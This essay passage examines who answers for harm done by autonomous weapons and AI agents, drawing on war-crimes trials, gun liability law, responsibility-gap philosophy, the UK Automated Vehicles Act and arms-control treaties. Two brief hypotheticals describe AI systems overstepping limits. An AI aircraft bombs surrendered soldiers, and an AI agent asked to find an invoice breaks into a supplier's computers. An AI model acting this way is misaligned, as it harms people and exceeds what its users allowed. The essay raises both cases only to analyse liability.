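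Galliott also expects humanitarian benefits. A weapon could recognise the symbol of the Red Cross and abort a strike, or refuse to fire on schools and hospitals. He points out that the treaty against chemical weapons stops soldiers from using tear gas in war, which may lead them to kill people they could have driven off. Forge could grant all this and still refuse to design the weapon, because he does not think it blameworthy to fail to prevent harm. Their deepest disagreement is over whether people have a duty to prevent harm. Without such a duty, a designer can always avoid blame by declining the work. Galliott believes the duty exists, so on his view an engineer who could have prevented a strike on a hospital and declined would bear some blame.

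Forge allows that defence and deterrence can justify supplying weapons, as they did for the tank factories, but he denies that the justification lasts as long as the design. His argument seems too sweeping as a case for banning all weapons research, but it defeats the claim that building a machine never matters morally until somebody deploys it. A builder who creates a lasting capacity to kill takes a risk with other people's lives, and needs a reason for taking it.

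### What courts require of suppliers

Criminal courts have convicted suppliers even when their customers freely chose to kill. In March 1946, a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, which supplied the poison gas Zyklon B. Bruno Tesch owned the firm, Karl Weinbacher was his second-in-command and Joachim Drosihn was its first gassing technician. According to *The Zyklon B Case*, the official report of the trial, the gas was intended for killing vermin, but the SS was among the firm's customers and the gas killed Allied nationals in the concentration camps.

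The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, told its members they had to be sure of three facts: that the camps had killed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew it was for killing people. The prosecution did not have to prove that the accused wanted anyone dead. Tesch denied knowing, but a former bookkeeper testified to having read a travel report in which Tesch said he had proposed using the gas to kill people. The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher. Both were executed on 16 May 1946, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi War Crimes Trials*.

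The court acquitted Drosihn. British military courts did not publish reasons, so the best guide to the acquittal is the judge advocate's advice. The judge advocate told the court to ask whether Drosihn had been in a position to influence the deliveries or prevent them. If not, he could not be guilty, even if he knew what the gas was for. Weinbacher, by contrast, ran the business whenever Tesch was travelling. On this approach, the drone firm's directors could be guilty while a junior engineer who knew just as much was not. Forge would say that the engineer should still have refused the work.

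Bruno Tesch would have had a weak case for the common supplier's defence that the customer would have bought the same thing elsewhere, because he swore in *Statement at the trial of Bruno Tesch* that his firm had the sole right to supply Zyklon B east of the Elbe. Knowledge of the murders was harder to prove higher up the supply chain. In 1948, American judges at Nuremberg acquitted directors of IG Farben, which part-owned the company behind the gas, of supplying it, because large shipments to the camps did not prove that the directors knew of the murders.

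Dutch courts reached a similar result to the Hamburg court in the case of Frans van Anraat, a businessman who sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. Van Anraat claimed he thought the chemical was going to the textile industry, but it is also an ingredient of mustard gas, which Saddam Hussein's forces used against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds. In 2005, a court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes, and after two appeals his sentence stood at sixteen and a half years. The judges found that he knew he was helping with war crimes, but acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the evidence did not show that he knew of any intention to destroy the Kurds as a group.

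Tesch and van Anraat were traders who had not invented the products they sold. Their cases show that a deployer's free choice does not clear a knowing supplier of blame, but they provide little evidence about designers.

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, is more demanding. Under Article 25(3)(c), a person who helps with a crime, including by providing the means, is liable if he acts "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A strict reading could clear a man like Tesch, whose purpose was to make money. Lawyers disagree about that reading, and some think that a supplier who means to equip a buyer for a crime he knows is coming has the required purpose, whatever his motive. Article 25(3)(d) also covers people who intentionally contribute to a group's crime while knowing that the group intends to commit it. The court can try only individuals, so it could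 not try the drone firm itself.

The two tests would apply to the firm's sales director as follows, assuming that the attack is a crime and that she had the power to refuse the sale.

| What she believed when she sold the swarm | Purpose test | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| The militia would attack the town, and she wanted it to | Guilty | Guilty |
| The militia would attack the town, but she only wanted the money | Disputed | Guilty |
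| An attack was quite likely, and she accepted the risk | Probably not guilty | Depends on the country; Dutch law can treat this as intent |
| Nothing was wrong, though a careful seller would have checked | Not guilty | Not guilty |

For weapons that could kill hundreds of people, the knowledge test is better than the purpose test. A supplier who knows about a coming massacre and is indifferent to it helps the killers as much as one who shares their hatred, and almost every supplier can claim to have acted for the money. Defenders of the purpose test worry about ordinary commerce. A bank or a fuel company deals with thousands of customers and knows things about some of them that look bad afterwards, so if knowledge were enough for blame, such companies might refuse to deal with whole countries. Under the knowledge test, though, a weapons seller has to give up only a sale whose result the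 seller already foresees.

### American gun makers

Gun makers know that criminals will use some of their products, though usually not which ones. In 2005, the US Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most civil suits against makers and sellers when somebody else criminally misuses a gun. The exceptions include suits against sellers who hand a gun to a person they should know is likely to misuse it, and against companies that cause the harm by knowingly breaking a law on selling or marketing guns.

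Victims can also sue over a defective design, but this exception has a limit that closely resembles Hart and Honoré's rule. If a deliberate act that was also a crime caused the gun to fire, the law treats that act as the "sole proximate cause" of the injury. In *Adames v. Sheahan* (2009), the Illinois Supreme Court applied the limit to a thirteen-year-old who killed a friend with his father's pistol, believing it was unloaded. Congress went further than Hart and Honoré, since the limit protected the manufacturer even though the boy's act was hardly an informed one. When the limit applies, victims can sue only the shooter or those around him, who may have little money.

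Mexico tried to use the exception for companies that break the law. It alleged that American manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, and that they designed some guns to appeal to the cartels. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*, the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit in June 2025. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers aided and abetted illegal sales, which would have required them to take part in the crime with the aim of bringing it about. Knowing that some dealers would break the law, and doing too little to stop them, was not enough. The court did not decide whether the criminals' free choices broke the chain of causation.

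The Hamburg court found that Tesch knew which customer was killing people and what it was using to kill them. A gun maker knows only that some of its guns will be used in murders, not which ones. A company that offers an AI model to millions of people is usually closer to the gun maker, at least until it learns what a particular user is planning. It would therefore rarely be liable under the law of complicity, even if it were nearly certain that somebody would misuse the model. Legislators who find that unacceptable would have to forbid selling or releasing the model.

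American federal law already bars almost all civilians from owning machine guns made after 1986, whatever they intend to do with them. The United States can thus excuse a manufacturer from paying for crimes committed with its pistols and still forbid it to sell the public more dangerous weapons. The reasons for protecting gun makers from liability also depend on the lawful uses of guns, such as hunting and self-defence. Congress did not extend that protection to the legal category that includes bombs and grenades.

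### A machine with no other use

Zyklon B was also used to kill lice, thiodiglycol is used in the textile industry, and most gun owners never shoot anyone. But suppose the firm builds a swarm that can only kill everyone in a town. It cannot search rubble, spare a hospital or shoot down another swarm, so most of Galliott's reasons for building autonomous weapons do not apply, and neither does Boden and colleagues' comparison with knives.

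Knowledge also becomes much easier to prove. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the US Supreme Court considered a drug company that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his practice could need. The Court held that proving a seller knew of a buyer's illegal plans takes less evidence when the goods are restricted and dangerous, like narcotics or machine guns, than when they are ordinary, like sugar. A sales director who had sold the militia a swarm capable of killing a town could hardly claim to have expected a harmless use.

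The firm's one serious remaining defence would be deterrence. It might have sold the swarm to a government that wanted only to frighten a hostile neighbour out of attacking. The swarm would then have a use even if nobody ever launched it. In Forge's terms this use is derivative, because the threat works only if the swarm can kill the people of a town. It would still be a benefit, and if the threat prevented a war, it could save more lives than a refusal to build.

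Whether the defence succeeds depends on who will control the swarm and its design in twenty years. Forge traces his interest in weapons research to the atomic bomb, which scientists developed in one context and the United States used in another, to the dismay of many of those scientists. They had at least built it for a government they knew, during a war against known enemies. The drone firm would have to predict who will govern its customer after the next election or coup, and whether anyone will steal or copy the design. Unless it can predict this with some confidence, it has no good reason to believe that building the swarm will prevent more deaths than it causes. A later commander who launched the swarm would be fully to blame for the attack, but the firm would still be to blame for making it possible.

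## Whether a deployer can answer for a machine that acts on its own

In the invented case of the drone swarm, the militia's commander was easy to blame because he knew what the drones would do. Suppose instead that a national army buys the swarm and a captain sends it to destroy an empty fuel depot. On the way, the drones attack a school and kill seventy people. Nobody ordered the attack, and neither the captain nor the firm's engineers foresaw it. If none of them is to blame, nobody can be punished under a rule that makes deployers answer for the harm their machines do.

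A flat ban on launching such swarms would avoid the problem, because the captain knows that he is launching one. The problem arises under rules that allow some launches and hold someone responsible when a launch goes wrong. Some philosophers and campaigners think the problem is serious enough to justify a flat ban.

### The conditions on blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would cause harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. He starts from two conditions that a person must meet to be responsible for an action:

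- **Knowledge:** the person knows the particular facts surrounding the action.
- **Control:** the person can freely decide to act, and can choose among suitable alternatives on the basis of those facts.

The manufacturer of an ordinary machine uses the manual to tell the user what the machine will do, and so passes control to the user. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

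Matthias thinks that learning machines upset this arrangement. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The manufacturer also could not have removed every such error beforehand, because the lift learns by trial and error. If the lift uses a neural network, engineers cannot directly inspect what it has learned and can only test how it responds to different inputs. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

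He grants in a note that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling the lift without proper warnings. In another note, he considers the reply that engineers can predict a learning machine's behavior statistically. They might know, for example, that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance. He seems to dismiss this reply too quickly when he objects that it doesn't guarantee that a given lift will make no mistakes. A drunk driver doesn't know whether he will hit anyone, but people still blame him because he knew the odds were bad.

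### Sparrow's three candidates

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the problem to war with the example of an aircraft, run by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom to charge when a machine does it.

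Sparrow considers the programmers first. They are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army took on the risk. And the more a machine learns from experience, the less its makers can predict or control its choices. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices with blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

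Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, and Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that some shells may land off target, and he answers for them. But armies want autonomous weapons because the weapons choose their own targets. Sparrow argues that if the machine really chooses, the officer's orders influence the result without determining it, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame him.

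The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that only someone who can be punished can be responsible, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that could move other people to sympathy. An army could dock a robot's wages or scrap it, but it is hard to imagine the robot suffering as a result. A robot that did suffer would be a moral person whose destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so the army would lose its reason for sending a robot instead of a soldier.

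Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to answer for them. He believes that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for each death, since otherwise an army treats its enemies "like vermin". He accepts that an occasional accident is nobody's fault, but he objects to a weapon that typically leaves nobody to blame, and concludes that deploying one would be wrong. Requiring a human to approve each strike would solve the problem, but he expects armies to drop the requirement because human approval is slow and an enemy can jam the radio link.

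Sparrow's case for excusing the officer is the weak point of his argument. If the weapon is unpredictable, the officer has taken a risk with other people's lives, as he does with artillery. If it is reliable, wrongful attacks will be rare, and Sparrow already tolerates rare accidents. His argument needs autonomy to be more than unpredictability, and he admits that what it adds is "somewhat mysterious". The comparison with child soldiers doesn't help him much either. If a man armed a ten-year-old and sent him into a village, few people would blame the man less because the child chose whom to shoot.

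### What the captain controls

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, develops this reply in detail. He says that a responsibility gap exists when three conditions are met: a machine that can make decisions but cannot be morally responsible does something, nobody is responsible for what it did, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. He argues that the second condition is not met, because the commander has enough control to be responsible for what the machine does.

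On his definition, a person controls an outcome if she can give an order that would make it occur, and it would not occur if she didn't give that order. Both conditions must hold in all relevantly similar situations, so a lucky guess does not count. Suppose tests show that the swarm attacks a building it should have spared on two missions in every hundred. The captain doesn't control whether the drones hit the school, because on most similar missions they would not hit it. But he does control whether the people nearby face a 2% risk of a wrongful attack, because they face it if he orders the launch and not otherwise.

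Philosophers call this kind of reasoning "tracing" because it follows responsibility back from the harm to an earlier choice. Wood (2024) similarly holds that a human will almost always be plainly responsible for the decision to deploy and for its consequences.

Himmelreich claims only that control over the risk partly explains why the commander is responsible. He leaves the knowledge condition aside and assumes the commander could have chosen not to deploy. A captain would be less responsible if a general had ordered the launch, or if the firm had falsely told the captain that the error rate was one in ten thousand. Tracing responsibility then leads past the captain to the general, or to whoever at the firm knew the real rate. Deployers can fairly be blamed for a risk only if someone has given them an honest estimate of it, and usually only the builder can do that.

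If the captain knew the risk and had a good enough reason to take it, he may have done nothing wrong. Himmelreich would still expect him to explain his decision, and perhaps to apologise. The families of the seventy dead might find that inadequate, but they could be in the same position after a justified artillery strike.

### Volunteers, groups and designers

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who study the ethics of digital technology, propose that an army may use an autonomous weapon only if a human accepts responsibility in advance for anything it does that nobody intended or could predict. *A Moral Bind?* (2023) summarises their proposal. They call this acceptance a moral gambit, since the person hopes that nothing will go wrong but agrees to take the blame if it does. That person could be a designer, a developer or a deployer.

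A person can agree to take the blame for a weapon's actions without deserving it, and an officer who hopes for promotion may not feel free to refuse. Taddeo and Blanchard's proposal that someone accept this blame makes more sense as a kind of guarantee, since a person who has staked her reputation on a weapon has a strong reason to ask how well it was tested. They rule out the proposal for lethal weapons, but they classify a weapon by the purpose of its use, so a swarm sent to destroy an empty fuel depot might count as non-lethal even though it could kill a school full of people by mistake.

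Groups may be responsible where no individual is, as Taylor argues in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?* (2021). The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and weigh the evidence, and controls what it chooses. An army or a weapons company with working procedures could pass this test. The military-industrial complex, a loose network of ministries, forces and contractors, might not, because nobody decides on its behalf. Taylor thinks it can make sense to hold such a network responsible anyway if this pushes it to become capable of responsibility, much as parents hold children responsible to help them become so.

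People usually object to blaming groups because it lets the individuals responsible escape blame. The judges at Nuremberg insisted that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". But a company can pay compensation and redesign its drones, which a disgraced captain cannot do.

Jai Galliott thinks writers on the responsibility gap have exaggerated it. In Galliott and Forge, he argues that designers cannot escape blame even for a weapon that runs out of control, because they know when they design it that its programming may be imperfect. He also wants manufacturers to have a duty to anticipate harm, and the governments that oversee them to share that duty, since profit sometimes outweighs morality. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, goes further and denies that the gap exists, because behind the machine there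 are only people and their decisions. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility among those people.

These replies do not all support the same rule.

| Reply | Who is responsible | Whom it supports binding |
|---|---|---|
| The commander chose to take the risk (Himmelreich, Wood) | The commander, if he knew the risk and could refuse | Deployers |
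| The chain of command divides responsibility (Schulzke) | Officers at several levels | Mainly deployers |
| Someone accepted responsibility in advance (Taddeo and Blanchard) | Whoever accepted it | Either |
| Groups can be responsible (Taylor) | The army, the manufacturer or both | Both |
| Designers know that weapons can go wrong (Galliott) | Designers and manufacturers, perhaps alongside users | Mainly builders |

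The case for holding the commander responsible is the strongest of these, but it depends on what the builder has told him. A ban that bound deployers but left builders free to withhold their test results would therefore be odd.

### Why command responsibility fits machines badly

A person can deserve blame even if no court can convict him. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, examines how prosecutors might charge someone like the captain. They could hold him directly responsible if he had launched the swarm to kill civilians, but he hadn't. They might then turn to the doctrine of command responsibility, which would require them to prove that a subordinate committed a crime, that the captain had effective control over the subordinate and knew or had reason to know of the crime, and that he failed to take reasonable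 steps to prevent or punish it.

Human Rights Watch finds a problem with each element of command responsibility. A crime requires a guilty mind, and a drone has none, so there is no crime for the captain to have prevented. He would have reason to know of the danger only after a warning sign, such as an earlier wrongful attack. He cannot punish a drone. He may be unable to stop one that acts faster than he can or has lost its radio link, so he may also lack effective control. A court can try a soldier who murders civilians without warning, but it cannot try a drone, which could kill several times before anyone had a legal duty to stop it.

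The doctrine does look unsuitable, though machines might make it easier to apply in one way. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's mistake should count as a warning about others of the same make or running the same program. It probably should, because identical drones are likely to share a fault, whereas a commander can learn little about the rest of a regiment from one soldier's crime. If an army circulated reports of each failure, its officers would soon be unable to claim that they hadn't been warned.

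Prosecutors could also treat the drones as weapons rather than subordinates. Human Rights Watch replies that the captain would still have to intend a crime, but international law does not always require that much. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that wilfully attacking civilians includes attacking them recklessly. A captain who launched near a school after reading about the swarm's errors might be guilty on that basis. But the International Criminal Court generally requires a defendant to mean to cause a result or to know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events, and a 2% risk would hardly meet that standard.

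### Suing the army or the manufacturer

The families might try to sue instead. Human Rights Watch concentrates on the United States because it thinks victims who cannot win there are unlikely to win elsewhere. The US government is immune from claims over combat, harm that occurs abroad, and policy decisions, which would probably include its choice of weapons. Courts extend much of this protection to military contractors. A manufacturer is immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the manufacturer did not hide a danger it knew about.

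Even without immunity, the families would still have to show a defect. A civilian death does not prove that a weapon malfunctioned, because the law of war permits some incidental deaths. To challenge the design, the families would usually need to identify a safer alternative, and there might be nothing comparable on the market. Courts might also consider the army that wrote the specifications a more suitable defendant than the firm that followed them. A no-fault fund could pay the families without proof of a defect, but Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would set one up. It adds that compensating a family is different from accepting blame for the death.

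Much of the difficulty in holding deployers to account comes from legal immunities that also cover weapons fired by humans. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes fired missiles that brought down an Iranian airliner. US courts rejected claims by the victims' heirs against the government, and also protected the manufacturer of the air-defence system. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, writes in an article from the Future of Life Institute that an army can sue a supplier over a bad product, but a person wrongly targeted by a weapon has no real legal recourse. Legislatures could change these immunities, but a ban on autonomous weapons would leave them in place for every other weapon.

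Asaro worries that commanders feel less responsible for a weapon as it becomes more sophisticated and less predictable. He would require them to show that they can fully control a weapon before they use it in war. This requirement applies to deployers, but they could meet it only if builders made controllable weapons. Taken literally, it would rule out any weapon that sometimes surprises its users.

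Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that would bind builders as well as deployers by banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Critics object that such weapons might reduce civilian deaths, and that it would be wrong to give up this benefit just so there is always a human to blame. In a 2016 report, Human Rights Watch answered that accountability also deters future crimes and gives victims redress. The critics would have the better argument if the weapons were known to save lives, but without some penalty for failure, armies and manufacturers have less reason to find out.

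### Charging the programmer

Human Rights Watch thinks that a programmer would usually escape conviction too, unless she had designed the weapon to commit crimes. Marta Bo, a scholar of international criminal law, is less pessimistic. In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), she treats the criminal responsibility of people who program autonomous weapons and self-driving cars largely as a question of causation. She argues that a programmer's control begins when development starts and extends to the machine's behaviour in use. A programmer may escape responsibility for risks inherent in the technology, but a risk that she could understand and foresee can be within her control, even if she is far from the battlefield.

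Matthias would say that the programmer loses control as the machine learns. Bo's approach suggests replying that somebody decided how much the machine would learn, from what data and within what limits. A firm that lets a weapon keep learning after delivery has chosen to give up some control, and can be responsible for that choice.

Even if an engineer foresaw a risk, the prosecution must also prove the state of mind that the crime requires. That may be difficult if many engineers worked on the code and none of them saw the whole. Suppose an engineer discovers that the drones sometimes mistake a playground for a military camp. If she deletes the test results, she is a plausible defendant. If she reports them and her managers sell the swarm anyway, the managers are more plausible defendants. The Hamburg court similarly convicted those who could stop deliveries of Zyklon B and acquitted a technician.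 War crimes also require a link to an armed conflict, which may be hard to show for code written in peacetime. A domestic offence of concealing safety information from a military buyer would avoid most of these problems.

### When the person in the driving seat stops driving

British law already contains an offence of that kind for cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a car as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to intervene. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for ensuring the car continues to meet this test. This will usually be the carmaker or the software developer. In 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

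The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, this person commits no offence if it speeds or runs a red light. If the car signals the person to take over, the immunity ends when the time allowed for doing so runs out. The user-in-charge remains responsible for matters other than driving, such as insurance. Some cars will make journeys with no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator must oversee those journeys.

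Regulators can fine the company, order it to fix the car, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation, but the company does not simply become liable for the driver's offences. It commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds required information, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Parliament thus dealt with the gap by removing legal responsibility from a person who was no longer driving and giving the company duties it can perform before anyone is hurt. It did this without deciding who is morally to blame for each crash.

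The same reasoning applies to part of what a weapon does. A captain who is not supposed to approve each strike is like the user-in-charge, and it would be unfair to blame him for how the drones distinguish a school from a barracks. The firm should answer for that. But while a passenger only chooses a destination, the captain decides to use force at a particular time, close to particular people. He should remain responsible for those decisions, however little he supervises the drones afterwards.

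The licensing scheme would be harder to copy for weapons. The Act's standard is that self-driving cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Regulators can check this over many journeys and withdraw a car after a few minor crashes. But an enemy will try to deceive a weapon in ways that no test anticipated, and the weapon's first serious failure might kill hundreds, however good its average record. And if the manufacturer kept its immunity from lawsuits, moving responsibility from the captain to the firm would leave the families with even less than they have now.

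Shifting responsibility to the builder suits AI agents better, at least when the builder runs the model. Suppose a customer asks an agent to find a missing invoice and the agent breaks into a supplier's computers. The customer had no reason to expect this and couldn't have inspected the model. The builder can look for similar behaviour across all its customers and stop the agent. As customers supervise less, more of the responsibility should pass to the builder. A customer who asked for the break-in would still be to blame.

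A builder could try to avoid this by telling customers to check everything the agent does. The Automated Vehicles Act guards against a similar trick by making it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself. For agents, an instruction to check everything should not protect the builder if no one could realistically follow it, for example because the agent takes a thousand actions a minute.

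With open weights, the builder cannot take over, because it does not control other people's copies. The Act would not let a car drive itself on British roads without a company to answer for it. A similar rule for agents capable of serious harm would forbid people to run them unsupervised until someone with the power to stop them, such as the firm hosting the copy, had agreed to answer for them.

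## Arms treaties that ban use and arms treaties that ban production

A law like the Automated Vehicles Act depends on a government that can make companies and drivers obey it. In war, the deployer is often a government, and its own courts may be unwilling to stop it. Governments have tried to restrain each other by treaty instead, and over the past century those treaties have banned very different acts. Some allow a state to build a weapon but not use it. Others prohibit placing the weapon in certain locations, or developing it at all.

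### What each treaty forbids

| Treaty | Acts it forbids | Acts it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol (1925) | Using poison gas or germs in war | Developing, making, stockpiling and selling them |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967), Article IV | Putting weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the moon or elsewhere in space | Building them, and firing them on missiles that pass briefly through space |
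| Seabed Treaty (1971), Article I | Placing such weapons, or installations for them, on the seabed beyond a 12-mile coastal zone | Building them, and carrying them in submarines |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Articles I and III | Developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping and transferring germ weapons | Work with germs for peaceful or protective purposes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article I | All of these acts for chemical weapons, plus using them and making military preparations to use them | Work with chemicals for permitted purposes |
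| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons (1995), Article 1 | Using lasers designed to blind, and transferring them to anyone | Developing, making and stockpiling them |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997), Article 1 | Using, developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring anti-personnel mines | Keeping a few to train people in finding and clearing mines |

The treaties on space and the seabed ban deployment in the military sense of putting a weapon where it is ready for use. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up little by signing them, because they kept their missiles and submarines. Neither treaty limits development. In February 2024, American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which Russia denied. Even if the officials were right, Russia would not break the Outer Space Treaty until it put the weapon in orbit.

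Neither treaty defines "weapons of mass destruction". In 1948, a UN commission defined them as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon with comparable destructive effect. A drone swarm that could kill the population of a city might therefore count, but the swarm in the invented case, which killed or seriously injured seventy people, would not.

The protocol on blinding lasers shows that drafters did not simply become stricter over time. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for different weapons. The protocol allows armies to keep using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, as they already did. It covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and exempts incidental blindness from lawful uses of other lasers. A state that joins may still make a blinding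 laser but may not supply one to another state or to a militia. Armies have not taken up blinding lasers as a regular weapon, so a ban on use can apparently hold without a ban on production. It probably helped that states agreed to the ban before any army depended on the weapon.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans production, but its first article does not mention use. The drafters left that to the Geneva Protocol, and in 1996 the member states declared that the convention effectively bans use as well. A state can hardly use a germ weapon without first acquiring one. The later conventions on chemical weapons and mines ban both use and production, so they bind both deployers and builders.

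### Why drafters went beyond use for gas and germs

Many states joined the Geneva Protocol with reservations. Britain, France and the Soviet Union, among others, promised not to use gas against other members, but only as long as their enemies kept the same promise. For these states, the protocol was in practice a promise not to use gas first. A state that meant to retaliate needed a supply of gas, so it had a lawful reason to produce and stockpile it.

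Those stocks were dangerous even when nobody intended to use them. In 1943, the American ship *John Harvey* carried about two thousand mustard gas bombs to the Italian port of Bari, in case Germany started using gas. German bombers sank the ship there in December, and the mustard gas killed more than eighty servicemen and an unknown number of civilians.

Stocks of gas also made it easy for a leader to change his mind. In July 1944, Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to assess coolly whether Britain would benefit from using gas on Germany. They advised against it, and he gave way. Britain had signed the protocol, but by then it had the gas ready and the decision depended on the expected advantage. Anyone trying to prevent an attack at that stage would have had to persuade a government at war. A production ban takes effect in peacetime, and a government that breaks it needs months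 or years to build plants and train troops. During that time other states may notice and respond.

Fear of retaliation was probably one reason nobody used gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War, so defenders of the older approach could argue that stockpiles helped to enforce the ban on use. But fear of retaliation protects only states that can retaliate. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, although all four countries had joined the Geneva Protocol. Ethiopia had no gas to retaliate with, and other governments did little to punish Iraq.

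A ban on production can fail too. The worst example is the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The convention had no inspectors, and it still has none, because talks on adding them collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, and by July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. But they could not confirm that members had declared everything, and investigators blamed Syria for several chemical attacks carried out after it joined in 2013.

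Mines raised a different problem because a soldier who lays one may be long gone when a farmer steps on it. A rule about careful use therefore requires the soldier to foresee who will walk there in ten years. The 1980 convention had a protocol of that kind, which restricted how armies could lay mines. Campaigners and a group of governments led by Canada thought it had failed and negotiated the complete ban outside the convention, but the United States, Russia, China and India never joined the ban.

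Five countries near Russia have since left the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania withdrew at the end of 2025, and Finland and Poland in early 2026. They shared Jai Galliott's worry about a state that gives up a weapon while its neighbour keeps it. But Finland had destroyed its stock of mines, so it could not lay them the day after it left, as it could have under a treaty that banned only use.

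### Chemicals and germs with peaceful uses

A ban on production does more harm than a ban on use when the weapon is made of something useful. Water companies use chlorine to kill bacteria, and armies used it as a poison gas in 1915. Doctors inject tiny doses of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, to treat muscle spasms. Laboratories need live germs to develop vaccines. People would die if a treaty banned all production of these things.

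The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon partly by its purpose. Under Article II, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. A town may therefore keep a tank of chlorine to treat its water, but the same chlorine would become a chemical weapon if an army started filling shells with it.

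The definition does not depend on a list, so it covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. It applied to the Novichok nerve agents used in Salisbury, England, in 2018, although member states did not add that family of chemicals to the convention's lists until 2019.

The lists guide inspectors, who cannot tell what a producer intends. Schedule 1 contains chemicals such as sarin that have almost no peaceful use, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Thiodiglycol, the chemical that Frans van Anraat sold to Iraq, is in Schedule 2. A country must declare any plant that makes more than one tonne of it a year, and a plant that makes more than ten tonnes is subject to inspection. Hydrogen cyanide, the poison in Zyklon B, is in Schedule 3, where the thresholds are higher because industry uses so much of it.

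A definition by purpose can also reach too far. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), American prosecutors had charged a woman under the law that implements the convention. She had spread irritant chemicals on the car, door and letterbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The chemicals were toxic and the purpose was plainly not peaceful, but the Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant the law to cover an ordinary local assault.

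The purposes test is a good answer to the objection that banning production would mean banning chemistry, but it would be harder to apply to software. An inspector who finds five hundred tonnes of thiodiglycol at a small ink factory knows something is wrong. Counting copies of a program would not help in the same way, because one copy can become a million in an afternoon. Inspectors would have to rely on what the program can do and what its builder says it is for.

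### From states to people and firms

These treaties directly bind states, not drone firms or militias, and a state has to pass its own laws before it can send anyone to prison. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to make it a crime for people and companies on its territory, and for its citizens abroad, to do what the convention forbids the state to do. The Mine Ban Treaty has a similar article. In Britain, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 makes it a crime punishable by life imprisonment to use, develop, produce or possess a chemical weapon, or to take part in transferring one. The act also covers what British companies do abroad.

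Japan had no law against making sarin in 1994, when police found traces of its by-products near a compound of the religious cult Aum Shinrikyo. The police also had reason to be cautious because the cult was a registered religious body. In March 1995, its members released sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people. Within weeks, parliament made it a crime to produce or possess the gas. A ban on using sarin would have let police arrest the cult's members only after the attack, when they could already arrest them for murder.

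National laws against production and transfer also spare prosecutors from having to prove what a supplier knew. Van Anraat's sales ended before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed, so his conviction depended on what he knew. Since 2000, the convention has barred its members from allowing transfers of thiodiglycol to non-members, and Iraq did not join until 2009. An exporter who repeated van Anraat's sales in 2005 would have broken that rule even if he believed the chemical was going to textile mills.

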